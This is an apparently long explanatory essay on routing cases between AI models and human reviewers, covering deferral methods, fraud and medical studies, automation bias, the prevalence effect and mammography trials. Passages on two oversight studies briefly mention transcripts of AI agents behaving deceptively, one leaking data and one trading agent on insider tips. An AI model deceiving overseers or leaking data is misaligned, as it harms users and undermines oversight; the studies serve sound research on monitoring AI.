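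Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a probability chosen in advance, and a router can defer whenever the set contains more than one answer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) recommends building deferral on such sets because learned routers need many expert labels and are tied to the experts they were trained with. But the guarantee holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the system up. The 150 confidently paid forgeries are 0.15% of the insurer's claims, so a system that is right 99% of the time could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee.

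### Unfamiliar cases that the model gets right

Suppose the insurer redesigns its claim form, and 5,000 claims arrive on the new version in the first month. The model has never seen the layout but decides 98% of these claims correctly, so it makes 100 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar input would flag all 5,000. If staff spent their 2,000 reviews on these claims, they would come across about 40 errors, whereas the 2,000 claims with the lowest confidence in the earlier example contained 800. A detector can do its own job perfectly and still be a poor guide to where the model is wrong. (To learn whether the new form is causing trouble, the insurer would need only a hundred or so reviews.)

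*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) argues that investigators' time is well spent only on cases where more data could reduce the model's uncertainty. That favours reviewing the new form over the minor neck injuries, since the insurer would learn little from another hundred reviews of those injuries. The paper also suggests that trusting a customer the model classifies as honest seems safe when this kind of uncertainty is low, but warns that researchers don't yet understand how well such measures work against an adversary. For example, a forger whose invoices closely resemble genuine ones would be classified as honest with low uncertainty.

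One compromise is to put a novelty detector in front of an ordinary router and send anything it flags straight to a person, as *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes. In this design, the organisation can adjust how unfamiliar a case must be before it is flagged, because the algorithm may still do better than the person on slightly unfamiliar cases. That seems right, but an organisation can adjust the detector only on kinds of unfamiliar cases it has already met, and the next kind may need a different setting.

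### Glaucoma photographs

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared several of these signals on a medical task, using about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye. Around 3% showed glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres and can cause blindness. Two of the seven systems learned to defer, and the other five deferred when a measure of uncertainty was high. Of those five, one used the model's top probability, one used an ensemble, and three made small random changes to a single network and measured how much its answers varied.

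They scored each system on the photographs it kept, averaging its accuracy on healthy eyes and on eyes with glaucoma. If a system hands over the cases it would get wrong, this score should rise as it hands over more.

On ordinary photographs, both learned systems improved at first as they deferred more cases, but one got worse past about 15% and the other past about 40%. One of them had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it would have diagnosed them correctly. Accuracy on the remaining photographs rose with the share deferred for three of the uncertainty measures, including the plain top probability, but fell for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network.

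The researchers then blurred the photographs or added random noise. Blur made little difference to most systems, but noise made them perform much worse. The learned system with the shortcut got worse at every rate of deferral, which means it was handing over photographs it got right and keeping ones it got wrong. The uncertainty measures did better overall, but only two still worked as intended. One was SWAG, which varies the network's weights according to how they moved during training. The other was a Bayesian network, which learns a range for each weight. Its uncertainty values were so small that setting a threshold would be impractical.

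These results are evidence against learned deferral when the input changes, but weaker evidence than they seem. Neither learned system was trained on any doctor's answers, so the study tests whether a system can recognise its own errors. It does not test whether a system can find the cases where a particular person would do better, which is the main promise of learning to defer. Wundram and Baumgartner also acknowledge that they tried only two learned methods on one dataset.

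Their last and most realistic test used photographs from a camera that had contributed nothing to the training data. None of the seven systems could classify these photographs acceptably, so there was no point in measuring deferral. A clinic with this camera should stop using the system entirely, and it needs an alarm that goes off when a whole batch looks wrong. Such an alarm is easier to build than a case-by-case router because it can pool weak evidence from hundreds of photographs.

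### Changing the rule when the input is strange

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that no single deferral rule works well when conditions change. Their two systems estimate how much relevant data the model lacks and use the estimate to choose a policy. In their fraud-detection tests, both systems beat the leading existing methods.

One such switch, described in Pearson's thesis, sends a case to the person with the best average record if the case lies far from the training data of every class. Otherwise, the system uses ordinary learning to defer. The reasoning is that the estimates behind learning to defer are least trustworthy on the least familiar cases.

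The thesis tested this on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones. Pearson scrambled 20% of the test applications by adding noise to the numbers and randomly switching some of the categories, and simulated five experts who together took 40% of the cases. The table gives the average error total per 100 applications, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as 0.056.

| Noise | Random cases to experts | Unfamiliar cases to experts | Learning to defer | Switching between the last two |
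|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.70 | 5.39 | 5.55 | 5.18 |
| Medium | 6.04 | 5.71 | 5.84 | 5.25 |
| High | 6.08 | 5.75 | 5.89 | 4.83 |

Switching helped most under heavy noise, when the detector identified nearly all the scrambled applications. When only the numerical fields were noisy, switching was no better than learning to defer (5.06 against 5.07). In Pearson's larger set of 500 scenarios, learning to defer beat sending unfamiliar cases to experts about 94% of the time when noise was light and experts could take at least 40% of the cases. Under medium and heavy noise, sending unfamiliar cases to experts did better about 78% of the time.

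The design is sensible, and the results show that each rule suits some conditions. But the experts' error rates came from a formula, so the results don't show that people handle unfamiliar cases well. The test conditions were also generous. The experts could take twice as many cases as Pearson had scrambled, while the insurer's staff can review 2% of claims. The systems also handled only applications that a separate model had flagged as suspicious, and that model missed about half of the frauds, which never reached the router.

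A router can also indicate when its own choice is uncertain. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* notes that a badly fitted router can jeopardise the whole arrangement, and lets the router return a set of options instead of a single "defer" or "keep". The organisation then needs a policy for claims the router cannot decide, and there may be too many of them to review.

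### Low confidence and human skill

Tests with simulated experts don't settle whether a router can find the cases on which real people do better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 420 people on 1,886 questions. Some questions required looking up facts or reading long documents, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, which answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers left one source of questions out of the routing tests because it was too easy for the model to leave room for improvement. They tuned the routing rules on 40% of the other 1,586 questions and tested them on the remaining 952.

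The model alone got 68.9% of the test questions right, against 49.9% for a majority vote of the human raters. The best routing rules, which compared confidence levels or used thresholds, reached 69.3%. The extra 0.4 percentage points amount to about four questions, and the study was much too small to rule out luck. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which limited the possible gain, and the routing rules mostly failed to achieve it. They kept the model's answer on at least 93% of questions.

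Confidence carried some information on a mixed set of 191 questions, where it scored about 0.8 at separating right answers from wrong ones. But on the 306 transcripts about deception it scored about 0.5, which is no better than chance. Adjusting the confidence scores cannot fix this. If a model gives 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, a developer can relabel 90% as 70%, but that doesn't show which answers are wrong.

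Xu and colleagues then looked at the questions on which the model was least confident, which many organisations would send to people. On the 122 such questions in the test set, individual raters working without help were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. A majority vote of raters was right 35.2% of the time, and chance could explain the difference from the model. These questions were mostly hard for people as well as for the model. Sending them all to individual raters would have lowered accuracy and cost money.

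On the low-confidence questions, however, someone who always knew whether to believe the majority vote or the model would have scored 53.3%. The best routing rule scored 41.8%, getting five more questions right than the model alone. That gain was not statistically significant, although an analysis of the raters' individual answers did find a significant benefit from combining them with the model.

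### A large opportunity that routers miss

Shi and colleagues repeated the exercise in July and August 2026 with tasks closer to AI oversight. Their 3,957 questions included judging whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user would prefer. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and took the most common answer of three raters as the human answer to each question. This time, people and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well. The next table divides the questions by whether unassisted people and the model each got them right.

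| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The model alone was right on 65.3% of questions and people on 62.5%. A perfect router would use the human answer on the 12.7% of questions where only people were right and the model's answer everywhere else, for a total of 78.0%. An actual router's accuracy is

65.3% + (human corrections it picks up) − (correct model answers it overrides).

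So finding the model's errors isn't enough. Sending a case to people gains nothing on the 22.0% of questions that both got wrong. If a router picks up more of the 12.7% that only people got right by sending them more cases, it will usually also override the model on more of the 15.5% that only the model got right.

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 set-ups, each combining a set of questions, a measure of confidence, a way of adjusting that measure and a pairing of people with a model. For each set-up they chose the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which makes the rules look better than they are. Even so, the chosen rules averaged 0.3 percentage points below people alone or the model alone, whichever did better.

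That comparison is demanding, since an organisation may not know in advance which source is better for each type of question. Across all the test questions, going with whichever side was more confident did beat Sonnet alone, by 67.9% to 67.0%. But a perfect router would have reached 79.1%, so the rule captured only about a thirteenth of the available gain.

Weak confidence scores were part of the problem. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and agreement among the human raters scored 0.64. Routers that relied on agreement among a model's repeated answers also missed the errors the model made every time. On instructions that would have been unsafe for the robot to follow, people would have corrected 39 of Sonnet's answers, but the router kept them because Sonnet had given each one five times out of five. A router trained to choose between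 people and Gemini 3 Flash, the other main model in the study, chose Gemini on every question and missed all 418 available corrections.

Another router, a language model, read the question and ignored confidence. It followed written guidance on what people are good at, drawn from the earlier study by Xu and colleagues. The guidance did not carry over well to the new tasks. When the researchers added worked examples to the instructions, the router changed its decision on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It described the same puzzle as careful step-by-step work when sending it to people, and as formal reasoning when sending it to the AI. The share of human corrections missed by both this router and the one based on repeated answers was about 59% across the three sets of questions about unsafe plans and deception, but only 3% or 4% in the other five sets.

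The researchers also looked inside Qwen3.5-9B for better signals, but no method they tried beat the better single source consistently across tasks. They then trained a predictor of when people would be right, which is half of what learning to defer requires. It scored 0.606, which suggests that predicting human errors may be at least as hard as predicting the model's, although this test used the earlier study's questions.

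### People's mistakes differ from models' mistakes

The gap between the perfect router and the real ones matters more because, in this study, a second AI could not supply the same corrections as people. On a scale where 1 means two judges are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, while people scored 0.41 with either model. A perfect router between the two models would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78.1% for people and Gemini and 79.1% for people and Sonnet. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the human raters overall, but people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions.

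The robot instructions show how this happens. Leaving aside tasks with many steps, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted. So when a person refused an instruction that Sonnet accepted, the person was right in 48 of 63 cases. An organisation could turn a pattern like this into a simple rule that doesn't need a confidence score. But people would have to check every instruction the model accepts, and the researchers found the pattern only after they knew the answers.

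### Help that removes the corrections

Both studies also tried to make people better reviewers with help from a model. Shi and colleagues showed some raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short justification. For other raters, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about.

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided questions, but the raters' answers became more like the models'. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its candidates. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided questions. On questions the models got right, raters improved by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points respectively. Help can therefore make reviewers more accurate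 overall but less useful for correcting the model's errors. If people correct 20.6% of Sonnet's errors instead of 36.7%, the share of questions on which they can improve its answer drops from 12.7% to about 7%.

In one example, a trading agent had received insider tips and reported to its manager that it had considered them. The reference answer was that the report was not deceptive, and three unassisted raters agreed. Three others saw Sonnet's candidate answers, which included both "deceptive" and "not deceptive", and all chose "deceptive", though none was more than 50% confident. The study's main model got this case wrong but was unsure, so a router would have deferred it to a person. Deferring would have corrected the mistake only if that person had not seen Sonnet's answers.

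Xu and colleagues found something similar. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing raters its two most likely answers raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Their version of dividing questions failed completely on deception. GPT-5-mini divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

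The evidence on help is weaker than the evidence on routing because Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign raters to the different kinds of help, so some of the differences could come from who took part. But the pattern is consistent across the two studies and two kinds of help, which gives an organisation a good reason to get a reviewer's own judgment before showing them the model's.

### How far these results reach

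The raters in both studies were online workers with experience evaluating AI, not specialists in the subjects they judged. An experienced claims investigator would probably correct more errors in claims than these raters did in biology or cultural trivia, and might also have a better sense of when they were right. CoDoC, the mammogram router described earlier, used only the AI's confidence score and still beat both the AI and the clinicians. Its readers were professionals, it had thousands of past cases with their decisions, and every case posed the same question. These conditions seem likely to explain the difference, and an insurer has them for its common types of claim.

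Shi and colleagues chose questions for difficulty, not novelty. They kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and excluded several others because models had nearly mastered them. Sonnet was wrong on about a third of the resulting questions, while the insurer's model was wrong on one claim in 20. We can't tell from this how people or routers would do on a new kind of case. The results cast doubt on the idea that a confidence score can pick the right cases for people, but they are weak evidence about whether unfamiliar cases should go to people.

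Some of the reference answers were also doubtful. One transcript was labelled harmless even though the AI agent had leaked data, so the assisted raters who called it suspicious were marked wrong. The two studies share a lead researcher and some sources of questions, so the second is not an independent check on the first. GPT-5-mini, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are also well behind the best models of late 2026. A stronger model might judge its own errors better, but it would also make fewer errors for people to correct.

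### Consequences for each routing rule

Sending unfamiliar cases to people depends on a detector, and detectors work best when the change is large. Heavy noise in a bank application is easy to catch, and a new camera should also be easy to catch if someone checks whole batches. The organisation can then stop the model and have people find out what has changed, which is a better use of their time than deciding each case by hand. When a new kind of fraud imitates ordinary claims, the rule cannot reliably identify what people should explore.

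Shi and colleagues found a potential gain of more than ten percentage points, which supports the idea behind learning to defer, but using general confidence scores achieved almost none of it. The method still makes sense for common types of case. For other cases, a good default is to let the person or the model decide, whichever performs better overall, and to make exceptions only for patterns that have held up on new data.

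Random audits need no detector, so these failures don't weaken the case for them, but audits do depend on the reviewer being right. When only the person or only the model was right on a question in Shi's study, it was the model 55% of the time. An insurer whose reviewers were no better than that could not treat every disagreement as an error by the model. It would have to investigate further, perhaps by calling the garage, so each audit would cost more than a single reading of the claim.

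Models make some of the same errors, so in automated search it is risky to use a second model as the only check on the first. People add more than a second model does, but the results on assistance suggest that they add less once they have seen the model's verdict. An organisation that lets models search its cases could have reviewers judge some cases, including some the models cleared, without seeing the models' verdicts, and then compare the answers.

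## How people judge cases that a model has chosen for them

Reviewers may know that a model chose a case even when its verdict is hidden from them. They may then look harder, try to guess the verdict, or expect to find something wrong in every file. Most simulations of deferral, including the CoDoC study, assume that people decide a deferred case as they would any other. Experiments testing this assumption have found that people's accuracy does change, for better or worse depending on what they know about the model.

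### Photographs from the Serengeti

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of deciding whether a photograph from a motion-triggered wildlife camera contains an animal. About seven in ten of these photographs are empty because heat or wind set off the camera. The researchers' system deferred to people on only about 1% of photographs, those where the model's score fell in an unreliable range. They estimated that this would cut human work from about 302 hours a month to at most three.

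Researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 pictures that a model had deferred to people. A quarter of the pictures came with no message, and the rest came with a notice that the model had deferred, the model's guess, or both. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right about exactly half.

People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred the case to them. Showing people the model's guess lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

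When people saw only the model's guess, a wrong guess lowered their accuracy more (by 8.7 percentage points) than a right guess raised it (by 5.1 points). Bondi and colleagues explain this by how often people would have agreed with the model anyway. Without any message, people agreed with it about 70% of the time when it was right but only 45% when it was wrong, so a wrong guess could sway more people. If these effects stayed the same size, showing the guess would improve overall accuracy once the model was right on more than 63% of the deferred pictures. It was right on about 58% of the full set of deferred pictures.

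Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice of deferral made people concentrate harder. In the experiment, only half the pictures came with the notice, so those pictures stood out. The effect might not last in a real review queue, where a reviewer who sees the notice on every case may soon ignore it.

### Advice with gaps in it

A model can also answer some questions about a case and withhold its answers to others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. The clinicians chose treatments on paper, using 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own treatment, and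 a patient may have any combination of them. The AI therefore made a separate prediction for each cause and could show some while withholding others.

Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see either all the AI's predictions (125 clinicians) or a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones (134 clinicians). The table covers only the conditions on which the AI was unreliable.

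| | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's wrong advice shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI abstains | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The rate of missed treatments is a percentage of the conditions that patients had, and the rate of unneeded treatments is a percentage of those they did not have. Withholding the wrong advice eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues think that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes. In respiratory failure, failing to treat may do more harm than treating unnecessarily.

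The drop from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of either change, but not the differences between the two groups that used AI, because both followed the same order.

The system for withholding predictions was also unrealistically accurate. The researchers built it using the known diagnoses, so it withheld every wrong prediction, along with some right ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. A real system would show some wrong predictions. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to abstention that is almost perfectly accurate.

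Among the 181 clinicians who had not used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the AI abstained than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was only 2 points higher, and their overall accuracy recovered fully. Experience may teach people what an abstention means. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and the researchers did not test these subgroup differences for statistical significance.

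These results don't contradict those of Bondi and colleagues, whose model had only one answer to give for each picture, so people who were told that it had deferred could infer that the picture was hard. When a model answers only two of three questions, people can mistake the lack of a third answer for an answer.

A router that learned from people's ordinary work may therefore overestimate how well they will do on the cases it defers to them. In the earlier worked example, deferring an ambiguous claim gained 10 percentage points after the cost of the review. If reviewers did 7 points worse on deferred claims, as the clinicians appeared to do, the gain would shrink to 3 points. An organisation should measure its reviewers' performance on cases the router has sent them.

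### Rare targets

People's expectations also depend on how often the queue contains something wrong. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched artificial images of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the prevalence effect.

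Some of these misses are slips that happen because people get used to pressing the "nothing there" button. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) notes that letting people correct their last answer removes such slips in easy searches but doesn't solve the problem in hard ones.

Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed at about 1% of scans. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 scans in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in this session. The radiologists knew that the second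 reading was an experiment, but this seems more likely to have made them less careful than more careful.

Two quantities from signal detection theory help to explain what changes. Let h be the share of targets that a person finds, and f the share of harmless cases that they wrongly flag. Let z convert each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

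d′ = z(h) − z(f) and c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2.

The first measures how well the person can tell targets from harmless cases. The second, c, measures how much evidence they require before flagging a case, so a higher c means fewer false alarms and more misses.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless cases did not change reliably. Professionals were not reliably different from novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction because effects were larger in smaller studies, which can happen when journals publish only striking results.

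Requiring more evidence can be sensible. Suppose a share π of cases are problems. To minimise the expected cost of mistakes, a reviewer should flag a case only if the evidence is more than

[(1 − π) / π] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a problem as from a harmless case. In the insurer's 2,000 least confident claims, 40% of the model's decisions are wrong. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the threshold for those claims is 1.5. In a random sample, where 5% are wrong, it is 19. For the 150 confidently paid forgeries, which are 0.15% of all claims, it is over 660. If a miss cost 100 times as much as a false alarm, these thresholds would all be 100 times lower, but the prevalence effect suggests that people adjust to how rare the targets are even when a miss is very costly.

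Even people who know exactly what to look for are likely to miss forgeries this rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches for illegal items in a game. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were at least looking for the rare items, whereas no reviewer at the insurer has been looking for forged invoices.

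### Suspicious queues and random samples

A queue that a model fills with suspicious cases should have the opposite effect, making reviewers too ready to flag. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave three radiologists 758 old mammograms without telling them that half came from women who had cancer or developed it within two years. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, other radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists caught 81% but cleared only 67%.

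Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their threshold. They warn that the same could happen when an AI sorts the riskiest scans into a separate list. But by the formula above, d′ also fell from about 2.4 to 1.3, which means the radiologists became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The most likely reason is that they could not see the earlier scans and patient histories that the original radiologists had. They also knew that no real woman would be called back for tests because of their decisions. The direction of the threshold shift fits other research, but these differences probably explain much of its size.

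The radiologists later read the same scans with an AI's assessment beside them. They caught fewer of the cancers (75%) and cleared more of the healthy women (86%). The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, so its advice moved them back towards their habits there. They changed individual readings from suspicious to clear 168 times and from clear to suspicious only six times. Of the 168 changes to clear, 57 were wrong.

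An insurer's reviewers would probably judge a queue of doubtful claims and a random audit by different standards, which would distort the estimated error rate. In the earlier audit example, that estimate was 5.0%. If reviewers missed 12% of the errors among the 1,500 doubtful claims and 30% among the 500 random ones, the two miss rates that Evans and colleagues found, the estimate would drop to 3.6%.

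False alarms would distort the estimate even more. If reviewers wrongly marked 5% of the 478 correct decisions in the random sample as errors, they would add about 24 errors. Each would count 197 times after weighting, so the estimate would nearly double. A second person should therefore check any error that reviewers report in a random sample.

The insurer could also mix the two groups without telling reviewers which group each claim came from. About a third of the decisions in the combined queue would be wrong, so reviewers would have less reason to relax when they reached a random claim. This should reduce misses but increase false alarms. It would fail if reviewers could easily recognise the random claims, for example because only those had complete paperwork.

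The prevalence effect also depends on how quickly reviewers learn the outcome. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that told people after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports that experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells adjusted to how common the cells were only when they received feedback. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect for jobs where people seldom learn the outcome.

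Without feedback, people can even drift the other way and include too much. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items into categories and, as one category became rarer, began to include items in it that they would earlier have left out. A reviewer who rarely sees a bad claim and never learns how any claim turned out might likewise start to flag trivial irregularities.

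### What happens to skill

The effects found so far come from what people expect to find in a queue, and may disappear when the queue changes. Working with AI for months might also make people less able to work without it.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to detect polyps. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, this rate fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, reported that exposure to AI still predicted a lower rate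 in an analysis that included patients' age and sex.

Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise, and speculated that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. But the study compared different patients at different times, so other changes at the centres, such as in the doctors' workload, might have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites evidence on the other side, a study by Okumura and colleagues that it describes as a reassuring signal about the same kind of AI assistance.

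The Polish result is a good reason to monitor how well people work without AI, but it is not strong enough to show that skill generally declines. It also concerns AI that helps while the doctor examines a case. A router changes people's experience differently, by taking most ordinary cases away from them.

Any plan to send people only unfamiliar cases raises the question of whether they can still recognise an odd case if they never see ordinary ones. The evidence is indirect. AuntMinnie's *Reading volume affects mammography performance* reports on research by Rawashdeh and colleagues, who found that radiologists who read more than 5,000 mammograms a year improved over their careers. Among those who read fewer than 1,000, performance was lower the longer they had been reading mammograms. The researchers concluded that "the ability to recognize what is normal" set the best readers apart.

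This fits the idea that people need to see ordinary cases to recognize odd ones. But radiologists who read many scans may differ from the rest in talent or training, and all of them saw mostly normal scans. Nobody seems to have taken ordinary cases away from one group of reviewers but not another, then tested both on something new. Until then, giving reviewers a regular share of ordinary cases is an easy precaution, and a random audit would provide them anyway.

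### Who reads the mammograms

The best evidence on dividing cases between AI and people in real work comes from breast screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every scan, and most of the women are healthy. Hospitals can use AI to reduce this work in several ways, only some of which still have a person look at the scans that the AI rates as low risk.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says the AI-supported system found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%.

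Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds and which were either missed or not yet visible at the last screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
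|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers caught by screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was worse by more than 20%, and it shows that this is very unlikely. It doesn't establish the 12% reduction in later diagnoses that the oncology site ecancer reported, because its confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

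Specificity was the same in both groups, which eases the worry that radiologists would recall too many healthy women if their list contained a high proportion of cancers. Because the AI both sorted the scans and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

A Spanish trial went further by testing a strategy in which nobody read the scans that the AI classified as low-risk. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read only about a third of the scans. The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for ordinary double reading. It also recalled more women for further tests (5.5% compared with 4.8%).

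An example with invented numbers shows why radiologists might stop reading the low-risk scans. Suppose 100,000 scans include 600 cancers, and the AI classifies 90,000 scans as low-risk, 60 of them with cancer. A radiologist reading the low-risk scans would encounter one cancer in every 1,500, and the prevalence effect suggests that they would miss many of these cancers. If they missed half, they would read 3,000 scans for every cancer they found. Among the other 10,000 scans, about one in 19 would have cancer.

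But if nobody reads the low-risk scans, nobody can notice a kind of tumour that the AI consistently mistakes for healthy tissue. The Spanish trial, which France's Institut national du cancer describes as a paired study of 31,301 women, compared the AI strategy with ordinary double reading of the same women's scans, so the researchers could see which cancers the AI strategy would have missed. A hospital that adopted the strategy and stopped double reading would lose this check and face the problem of selective labels, because it would learn of missed tumours only when women fell ill or came back for their next screening. Random audits would do little to make individual diagnoses more accurate, because 1,000 low-risk scans in the example would contain fewer than one cancer on average.

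The Swedish design is therefore safer where new kinds of case are a concern. A person still looks at every scan, and radiologists stay familiar with normal ones. The Spanish design makes more sense where a shortage of radiologists would otherwise mean screening fewer women, provided the hospital tracks interval cancers closely.

A third option is to add the AI as an extra reader. In a trial of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, an AI read each scan independently alongside two radiologists. *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases* (Iversen, 2025) reports that radiologists were significantly less likely to recall women whose scans only the AI had flagged, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. Along with the 168 reversals in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, this suggests that radiologists more readily accept an AI's judgment that a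 scan is clear than its judgment that one is suspicious. That would be a serious weakness in a system meant to bring overlooked cases to people's attention.

### Judging first, seeing the advice later

One remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the model's. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes an experiment in which 31 people searched mammograms and saw the detection software's finding only after they had selected a suspicious area themselves. This produced a small but significant benefit when cancers were rare, but none when they were common. The software's misses no longer affected people's performance. The participants were students, so the result is only suggestive for radiologists.

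Advice from people can also come too early. In the Netherlands, Geertse and colleagues tested whether warnings from the radiographers who took the images helped radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?*, they concluded that showing the warnings during the first reading was not effective.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the model's answer would also preserve human corrections, which raters in the last section made less often once they had seen a model's answers. But reviewers take longer this way, and may still abandon a correct judgement after seeing the advice. An organisation can at least record their answers before and after the advice to find out how often that happens.

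### Planted cases

Evans and colleagues planted mammograms to measure how many cancers radiologists missed, and suggested that hospitals could do this routinely. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection systems, which insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, notify screeners as soon as they find a planted image, and track each screener's results.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T among slightly misshapen Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with planted Ts to every 250 real displays and told the students how they had done on the planted ones, the students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms.

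In the second experiment, which is more relevant to new kinds of case, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students found more of the real Ts, but no more of the real Os. A later experiment, in which 80% of the planted targets were of one kind, used eye tracking to explain this result. Students looked first at items that resembled the target they had met most often, but did not inspect more items in total.

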